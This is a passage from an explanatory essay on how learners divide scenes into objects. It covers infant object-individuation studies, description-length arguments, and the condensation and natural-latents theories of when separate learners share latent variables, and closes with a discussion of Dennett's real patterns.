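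| 12 months | 8.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 4 of 16 |

The younger infants could work out that there were two objects if they briefly saw both toys at once. In one experiment, only 4 of 12 infants who had seen the toys together then looked longer at two toys, compared with 9 of 12 who had only seen them one at a time. Both groups took about the same number of trials to lose interest in the toys, so the second group had probably taken in their appearance just as well. *Bases for object individuation in infancy* tested the same question by measuring how infants searched by hand, and again found that infants didn't use appearance or kind to tell objects apart until about 12 months.

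The 10-month-olds' merge may be correct in terms of description length. In the rectangle language, a second object takes 28 bits. One object with two appearances needs a second size and grey level, which take 16 bits, and a rule that it looks one way on the left and another on the right. If that rule takes fewer than 12 bits, the merged description is shorter. Adults reject it because they know that ducks don't turn into balls, so for them the rule takes a lot of bits.

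Xu and Carey's explanation is similar. They think young infants have only a general concept of a physical object and use location and path to judge how many objects there are. Infants later acquire concepts such as "ball" and "bottle", which specify what can change and what can't. They have to learn this separately for each kind of object, since a plant can grow but a chair can't. Parents' reports of which words their infants understood fit this timing. Of 23 infants aged 10 months, 13 understood at most one of the four words for the toys, while 11 of 13 infants aged 12 months understood two or more. This is a correlation between two things that develop around the first birthday, so it can't show that words cause the change.

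The failure has other possible explanations. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, distinguish event mapping, where infants compare two separate events, from event monitoring, where they follow just one. Xu and Carey's task requires mapping, because infants have to relate the toys' movements behind the screen to a later display without it. They might represent two toys and then fail to make the comparison. Infants do notice when a large ball goes behind a screen and a small one comes out, if the screen is too narrow to hide both, which supports this explanation. But as Xu and Carey had pointed out about earlier studies, surprise at a change doesn't imply that the infant represents two objects. An infant could represent one ball and be surprised that it shrank.

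Lin (2024) treats noticing a feature and using it to count objects as separate steps. In Lin's example, infants as old as 12 months may know that size matters in a certain type of event and still not use size to tell how many objects there are. If so, infants who succeed at 12 months with a ball and a bottle probably rely on the two being different kinds of object, a possibility that Xu and Carey's data left open.

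Infants also merge objects when nothing is hidden. In *Infants’ ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, 10-month-olds saw a cup perched on a shoe and didn't treat them as two objects until one moved independently of the other. Twelve-month-olds and adults didn't need to see this movement. A learner that describes still images in regions of uniform colour would tend to make the opposite error, separating the shoe from its laces as well as from the cup.

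One of Xu and Carey's conditions tested simplicity almost directly. A single toy moved back and forth behind two screens and was visible in the gap between them. More toys could have been hidden behind the screens, but the simplest assumption is that there was only one. The 10-month-olds looked longer when shown two toys, but only 7 of 12 had a stronger preference for two than at baseline, and Xu and Carey suggest they may just have found a second toy novel. Spelke and Kestenbaum's 4-month-olds had no reliable expectation of either number. So infants seem to infer a second object when a path is broken, but there is little evidence that they rule one out when a single object would explain what they see.

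### Fifty-two cards or four suits

Adults don't always agree with one another either. Juengling tested his program on a boundary benchmark drawn from the Berkeley collection of photographs. Several people outlined the things in each photograph, and each person chose how many segments to draw. They often differed in how finely they divided the scene, so that one person might outline a man while another outlined his face, shirt and hat. Many of these outlines are still compatible, because one person's segments fit inside another's.

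There may be no fact that settles such disagreements about how to divide a scene. Feldman, Singh and Froyen contrast grouping with estimating depth, colour or motion, which we can measure independently of anyone's perception. Xu and Carey make the related point that "how many are there in a pack of cards?" has no definite answer until we say what to count, because the pack contains fifty-two cards, four suits and billions of molecules.

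Froyen and colleagues' model can divide the same scene at several levels. It starts with every dot as its own group and merges neighbouring groups until one is left, which produces a tree with a possible division at each level. Each division has a probability, so the model can favour two contours while keeping the whole figure as a less probable alternative. A person counting the chairs in a stack and a person carrying the stack could use different levels of one tree. The tree can't represent divisions that cross, such as dividing a page into lines and into sentences.

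The number of objects a person seems to represent can also depend on the task, even when the scene and the person's knowledge stay the same. An infant who notices that a ball has shrunk behind a narrow screen may not count two balls after the screen is gone, so it would be hard to say how many objects the infant represents without naming the task.

### What would count as a match

Agreement with one person's outlines is therefore weak evidence that a model divides scenes as people do. A better test is whether the model's division changes when people's does. A model should merge or separate the cup and the shoe according to how they move, and should infer a second toy when two have been in view at once. Where people's answers are mixed, as for many arrangements of six dots, the model's probabilities should roughly match the proportions of those answers. The model's division into parts should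 also fit inside its division into wholes, and asking it about parts shouldn't produce fragments that nobody would name.

Even a model with the shortest possible description of a set of images could fail these tests, because people also use information that isn't in the images, most clearly motion. According to Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013), infants first rely on place and path to tell objects apart, and this information appears to dominate in adults too. A still photograph shows where things are at one moment but not the paths they take, so slot networks trained on photographs have to rely more on cues such as colour and texture. Ten-month-olds evidently notice these cues but don't use them for counting.

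People also expect objects to be solid, so that two can't occupy the same space at the same time. In a language of rectangles and layers, describing a ball that passes through a wall takes no more bits than describing one that passes in front of it. A learner could discover that balls bounce off walls only if its films included enough collisions for a law of bouncing to save bits.

How people divide a scene also depends on what they use things for. Xu and Carey borrow an example from the philosopher Eli Hirsch, in which a crusher slowly flattens a junk car. The metal follows a continuous path, and each frame of a film would differ only slightly from the one before, so a tracker could keep the same object throughout. Yet at some point we say that the car no longer exists and that a lump of metal has taken its place. When we say this depends on what cars are for, and the number of bits needed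 to describe the next frame need not jump at that point.

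## Would two learners that compress well agree on the same parts?

Learners that predict the same data and describe it economically don't always arrive at the same parts, since the shortest description need not have parts at all. Two programs can also find different numbers of objects in the same photograph because their description languages differ. Two recent theories, condensation and natural latents, add conditions under which learners provably share much of what their latent variables contain.

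### Six bits in a block

Suppose a learner has to record four photographs, X₁ to X₄. X₁ and X₂ show the same ball, and bit A gives its colour. X₃ and X₄ show another ball, and bit B gives its colour. Each photograph also has its own bit for lighting. All six bits are independent coin tosses.

The six bits have 64 equally likely settings. One learner numbers the settings from 0 to 63 in a scrambled order and stores the number of the one that occurred, which takes 6 bits. Another stores A, B and the four lighting bits separately, which also takes 6 bits, so MDL scores them equally. But to find X₁ alone, the second learner reads only A and one lighting bit, while the first has to read all 6 bits of its number, because each may depend on all six original bits.

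*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) uses "compression" for packing data into the fewest bits and "condensation" for sorting the bits so that each question can be answered from only a few of them. Minimising total length can favour mixing separate pieces of information in the same bits, as a weather record in *Condensation & Relevance* (Demski, 2026) illustrates. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the codes 0, 10 and 11 average 1.5 bits per day, which is the minimum, and each day has its own code. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, the same codes average 1.67 bits, but the minimum is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A learner can get closer to that minimum by coding five days together, so that no bit belongs to a single day. The 243 possible combinations fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 per day.

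A good argument on the other side is that reuse shortens descriptions, as it did for the ten identical patches. A learner that stored each of the four photographs separately would need 8 bits, because it would store both ball colours twice. In Demski's example, reference notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, so putting the equations in their own notebook saves storage. If a learner has many scenes and a language that allows reusable parts, its shortest description will therefore often have parts. But the saving comes from storing shared information only once, and the scrambled number does that too, so a penalty on total length discourages repetition but not mixing.

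### Counting the bits behind each answer

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, replaces total length with the amount a learner has to retrieve. It starts from given variables X₁ to Xₙ that all the learners accept, which can be measurements or any other quantities someone might ask about. Each latent variable Y_S has a label S, the set of given variables it contributes to. In the example, A has the label {1, 2} and the lighting bit of X₁ has {1}. The latent variables that contribute to a given variable must together determine it exactly.

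To answer a question about a set Q of given variables, the learner retrieves every latent variable that contributes to any of them. The conditioned score is the number of bits this takes on average:

score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all latent variables above Y_S), over every S that overlaps Q

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state a variable, and the bar means the reader already knows whatever follows it. A latent variable is above Y_S if it contributes to everything in S and to something outside S. Any question that requires Y_S also requires the variables above it, so the learner can use them to shorten the description of Y_S.

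The score can never be lower than H(X_Q), the information in the answer. A condensation is perfect if its score equals H(X_Q) for every question. The sorted store is perfect, since it takes 2 bits for X₁, 3 for X₁ and X₂ together, and 4 for X₁ and X₃. Storing each photograph separately works just as well for questions about one variable, but takes 4 bits for X₁ and X₂ together, because the learner reads A twice. The theory therefore needs questions about several variables at once.

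Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, set out Eisenstat's conditions for a perfect condensation. Apart from the rule that latent variables must determine the data, there are two:

- Each given variable, taken alone, determines every latent variable that contributes to it. The ball's colour must be readable from X₁ and also from X₂.
- The latent variables depend on one another only through those above them. Given A, the lighting in X₁ must contain no further information about the lighting in X₂.

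### The agreement theorem

For a set S of given variables, Eisenstat treats the latent variable for S, combined with those for all larger sets containing S, as a concept. Eisenstat proved that if two learners have perfect condensations of the same given variables, then for every S, each learner's concept determines the other's.

The variables above have to be part of the concept because learners can encode details relative to different things. In the photographs, one learner could store whether the lighting bit of X₁ is 0 or 1, and another could store whether it equals A. Both encodings are perfect condensations, but the two versions of the bit give no information about each other unless A is also known, in which case each determines the other. Similarly, one model of a car might store a wheel's position in the street and another its position relative to the car. The two models match once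 we include the car's position.

Eisenstat proved an approximate version for scores slightly above the minimum. Some of the information in a concept may then have leaked into neighbouring concepts, but a slightly larger collection of the other learner's latent variables than the exact counterpart still almost determines the concept. The upper limit on the remaining uncertainty grows as the latent variables become harder to recover from the data and as they depend more on one another in ways the perfect structure doesn't allow.

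### Four clusters in two groups

Gillen and Chiang illustrate the score with 36 points in a plane. The points form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups, with the centres in each group close together. All four clusters have the same shape, which may be round or stretched along either diagonal.

A simplified version divides the plane into 1,024 regions, each region into 64 districts, and each district into 16 plots. Each group gets a random region, each cluster a random district in its group's region, and each point a random plot in its cluster's district. Specifying a region takes 10 bits, a district 6 and a plot 4. Points 1 to 9 form one cluster and points 10 to 18 another in the same group. Points 19 to 36 form a second group, also with two clusters of nine. All 36 points together take 2 × 10 + 4 × 6 + 36 × 4 = 188 bits.

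The table compares three models. The hierarchical model has a latent variable for each group, cluster and point. The sequential model generates each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model generates words. The third model stores everything in a single vector, as many image generators do.

| Question | Information in the answer (bits) | Hierarchy | Sequential model | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
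| Point 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 188 |
| Point 36 | 20 | 20 | 188 | 188 |
| Points 1 and 2 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 188 |
| One point from each cluster (1, 10, 19 and 28) | 60 | 60 | 156 | 188 |
| All 36 points | 188 | 188 | 188 | 188 |

All three models compress the full data equally well, but only the hierarchy has the lowest possible score for every question. Its latent variables are the groups, clusters and points, which are also the ones most people would name.

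In Gillen and Chiang's original version, even the hierarchy doesn't quite reach the minimum score, because one point gives a fairly good but inexact estimate of its cluster's centre and reveals little about the cluster's shape. The excess is the uncertainty that remains about the retrieved latent variables after seeing the points in question. Condensation therefore works best when a few observations are enough to determine each latent variable.

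### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can be sure that its latent variable will translate into another's. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each learner's latent variable Λ explains everything that links the observables, a condition they call mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

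Alice can be sure that Bob's latent variable determines hers, whichever one he uses, exactly when hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it precisely from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk give us almost no information about a distant chunk.

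If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, it must be something they have in common. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ trivially explains its own link with X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so X₁ must determine her variable, and by the same argument so must X₂. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

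Simplicity penalties matter here because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. In the photographs of the first ball, the colour A satisfies mediation with 1 bit, while the whole of X₁ takes 2. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that learners with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents for this reason. Unlike the translation guarantee, which is a theorem, this claim about training is a conjecture.

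The guarantee also holds approximately. If the errors in mediation and redundancy are at most ε_med and ε_red bits, Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000. The second batch determines whether heads or tails was the majority in the first to within 0.058 bits on average, because the two batches usually have different majorities only if the coin is nearly fair. The theorem therefore implies that the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

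The 4 by 4 patch from the grey image is a similar case. Suppose two frames either both contain the patch in a known place or both lack it, with equal odds. At a contrast of 20 and noise of 10, each frame leaves less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty about whether the patch is there. Any latent variable that fully explains the link between the frames must therefore encode the patch's presence almost exactly. If the patch is a single pixel, one frame leaves about half a bit of uncertainty. The bound is then slightly more than 1 bit, which guarantees nothing because a yes-or-no variable can't have more than 1 bit of uncertainty.

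### How the two theories fit together

A natural latent is a single variable, while a condensation can have many. The four photographs together have no useful natural latent, because X₃ contains no information about the first ball and X₁ contains none about the second. The condensation represents the balls as separate variables, A and B.

Gillen and Chiang proved that each construction yields the other under suitable conditions. In an approximate condensation, all the latent variables that contribute to more than one observable together form a weak natural latent, meaning that we can recover it after leaving out any one observable, though perhaps not from one observable alone. For the photographs, this latent consists of A and B, and we can recover both from any three of the four photographs. The condensation yields a full natural latent for any group of observables that has no finer shared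 structure inside it, such as X₁ and X₂.

Conversely, a natural latent becomes a condensation if we put it at the top and let each observable be its own private latent variable. The errors in mediation and redundancy then add together. This construction makes Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem.

### Where agreement fails

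Neither theory guarantees that suitable latent variables exist. Demski notes that some data have no perfect condensation, even an approximate one. A small example is two independent fair coin tosses, X₁ and X₂, and a third bit, X₃, that records whether they differ. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no two share information that a latent variable could hold. Yet the three together contain only 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third.

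A learner could store all three bits separately. It would then read 3 bits to answer a question about all of them, 1 more than necessary, and would read the minimum for every other question. Or it could store only X₁ and X₂ and compute X₃ from them, which means reading 1 unnecessary bit only when the question is about X₃ alone. The three bits are interchangeable, so it could instead compute X₁ or X₂ from the other two. Across all possible questions, these four sets of parts lead to the same total number of unnecessary bits read.

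Even where a perfect condensation exists, the parts depend on how the learners divide the data into given variables. Suppose we group the four photographs into two pairs, X₁ with X₃ and X₂ with X₄. Both ball colours now contribute to both pairs, so they have the same label. Latent variables with the same label count as one, so A and B merge into a single 2-bit variable. The colours of two balls in a film merge in the same way if the given variables are whole frames and both balls appear in every frame. They can stay separate if the given variables are small patches of each frame. Both agreement theorems assume that the learners share the same given variables, and Demski points out that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

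Objects of similar size cause another difficulty. Under Eisenstat's conditions for a nearly perfect condensation, a latent variable must be recoverable from any k of the observations it contributes to, for some threshold k. For the learners' latent variables to match one to one, the sets of observations for any two of them must also differ by more than k.

Suppose a tree covers 1,000 measured points, 300 of them on one huge branch. If we can't tell the tree's rough shape without measuring that branch, the other 700 points are not enough to recover it, so k must be more than 700. But the tree's set differs from the branch's by only those 700 points, so k must also be less than 700. A five-point twig causes no such conflict. If any 100 of the tree's points reveal its rough shape, k can be 100.

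In other data, it takes a few of one learner's latent variables to match one of the other's. Take a random walk that moves one step left or right 1,024 times. One learner might describe it by starting with the position at step 512, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another might start with the position at step 400. Both are reasonable, because any position in a random walk separates the steps before it from the steps after it.

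Encoding the position at step 512 takes about 5.5 bits, and still takes 4.5 if we know the position at step 400. If the second learner also has latent variables for steps 500 and 520, knowing those reduces this to 2.2 bits. So a few of one learner's finer variables nearly determine each of the other's, but no variable has a single counterpart.

Eisenstat suspects that the colours at different points of an ordinary visual scene often have no nearly perfect condensation either. One possible fix is to replace the count k with a geometric condition, since 100 points scattered over a region show more of its shape than 100 points in one corner. But some data have structure at every scale. In models of a magnet near its critical temperature, large regions that point one way contain smaller regions that point the other way, which contain even smaller ones, so there is no gap in size at which to separate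 one latent variable from the next.

Demski's main objection is that the theory's account of retrieval is too simple. It ignores the time a learner needs to compute an answer, and it requires the learner to retrieve every latent variable that carries a relevant label. If the learner could choose more cleverly what to look up, it could store a compressed answer to every possible question and read only the one it needed. The shared parts would then disappear, unless storage were also penalized.

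### Do real data meet the conditions?

The conditions are easiest to meet for things that show clearly in many parts of the data. A car's colour shows in almost every patch of its body, so two learners that divide a photograph into patches would probably both represent it, but the car's weight doesn't show in any patch. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate, and the size of the error needs to be measured in each case.

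In 2026, an experimenter computed the condensation score for features from small networks, using the positions of tokens in a short text as the given variables. One test used artificial data with eight tokens and seven hidden yes-or-no facts. One fact concerned all eight tokens, two each concerned half of them, and four each concerned a neighbouring pair. Each fact was true 15 percent of the time. Features from a sparse autoencoder achieved 86 percent of the best possible improvement in score over storing each token separately. They scored best when each feature was on for 15 percent of the inputs, the same rate at which each fact was true.

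Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and random directions both did much worse on these data. The methods ranked in the same order on the opening words of children's stories, but the gaps between them were smaller.

The ranking changed when GPT-2 read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, with principal components scoring better than the sparse autoencoder. The shared information in this task is which of 50 possible words came first, and each method could use four yes-or-no features. The autoencoder did badly because it split this one choice into a separate feature for each word. Each feature was on for about 2 percent of inputs, so four together gave only about 0.6 bits. The principal components were each on for about 20 percent of inputs, and four such features can give up to 2.9 bits.

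These tests compare ways of extracting features and don't examine the agreement theorem. One could test the theorem by training several networks separately, finding condensations with good scores for each, and checking whether their concepts determine one another. *The Plan*, an update on Wentworth's research, proposes a related experiment that varies the architecture and the data and looks for convergence in what the networks represent.

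Wentworth and Lorell already see wide convergence in practice. People understand one another's words, researchers find human concepts inside neural networks, and parts of separately trained networks often work together. However, most large networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made, at a scale that suits human senses, so their agreement could come from shared data and similar training methods. Leask and colleagues' larger dictionaries also contained concepts missing from the smaller ones, which is evidence of disagreement. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because nobody had checked whether those dictionaries were good condensations.

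### Real patterns

If all economical learners must share a latent variable, that variable may stand for something real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) proposes a link between compression and reality. As Geometry Matters summarises the criterion, a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find that description.

Dennett's main example, in a paper from Bedau and Humphreys's anthology, is six pictures of 900 black or white dots each. A program drew the same regular bars in all six, then added between 1 and 50 percent noise. One can describe each picture as perfect bars plus a list of the wrong dots. With 1 percent noise, the list has nine dots at about 10 bits each, so it takes 88 bits, compared with 900 for recording every dot. With 10 percent noise, the list takes about 880 bits and saves almost nothing, but the best code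 for random errors at that rate needs only about 420. Even with 33 percent noise, the best code takes 823 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern if describing them takes fewer than 77 bits. With 50 percent noise, no trace of the bars remains.

The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett discusses a single signal. Noise is easy to describe if the aim is only to produce more pictures of the same kind, because a program can generate its own random values. Condensation and natural latents concern probability distributions over many possible data sets, so they apply more directly to the process that produced the six pictures than to any one picture.

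Compression is also a lenient test of whether a pattern is real. Describing the shaded square as three flat strips takes about 163 fewer bits than describing it as one flat rectangle, so the strips count as a real pattern by this test, although the image contains only one square. McAllister raises a similar problem for an older account of scientific evidence. Data contain many patterns, but the world may contain relatively few phenomena, so we need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. Suñé and Martínez have proposed a stricter formal definition of a real pattern based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data when given some other information as input.

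Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own share of noise, and that both patterns could be real. The agreement theorems limit this freedom where their conditions hold. For example, two good condensations of the 36 points have to share the clusters. But two learners can divide the three bits or the random walk differently without either being wrong, as Dennett allowed.

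According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming a single correct way to represent the world. Demski thinks the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this view, since it gives conditions under which there is one correct set of latent variables, up to relabelling.

A sceptic can accept these theorems and still hold that latent variables are only summaries of data. In a perfect condensation, each latent variable is a function of any one of the given variables it contributes to, so it contains no information that isn't already in the data. The theorems therefore guarantee agreement in exactly the cases where a latent variable could be a mere summary. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* defends a view of this kind, in which our everyday picture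 of the world represents a structure in sensory data. The agreement theorems also don't assume that either learner is right, unlike theorems about recovering a known generator, so Alice and Bob could share the same latent variables and make the same mistaken predictions.

Suppose one learner represents the ball as still existing when it rolls behind the box, while another uses a law by which balls vanish and reappear. Both make the same predictions about every frame. The ball's colour is visible on either side of the box, so the theorems can require both learners to represent the colour, but they don't require the learners to agree on whether there is a ball behind the box. The first learner's theory is simpler, but that is a reason to prefer it only for someone who already takes simplicity as a guide to what exists.

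New observations can sometimes settle such a dispute. Stern (2013) recalls in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* that critics attacked Ludwig Boltzmann's explanation of heat for introducing "metaphysical" entities that nobody could observe directly. In 1905, Einstein showed that visible particles in a liquid should jitter in a way that only the statistical theory could explain. A second camera behind the box would settle the dispute about the ball, because the two learners predict different pictures from it.
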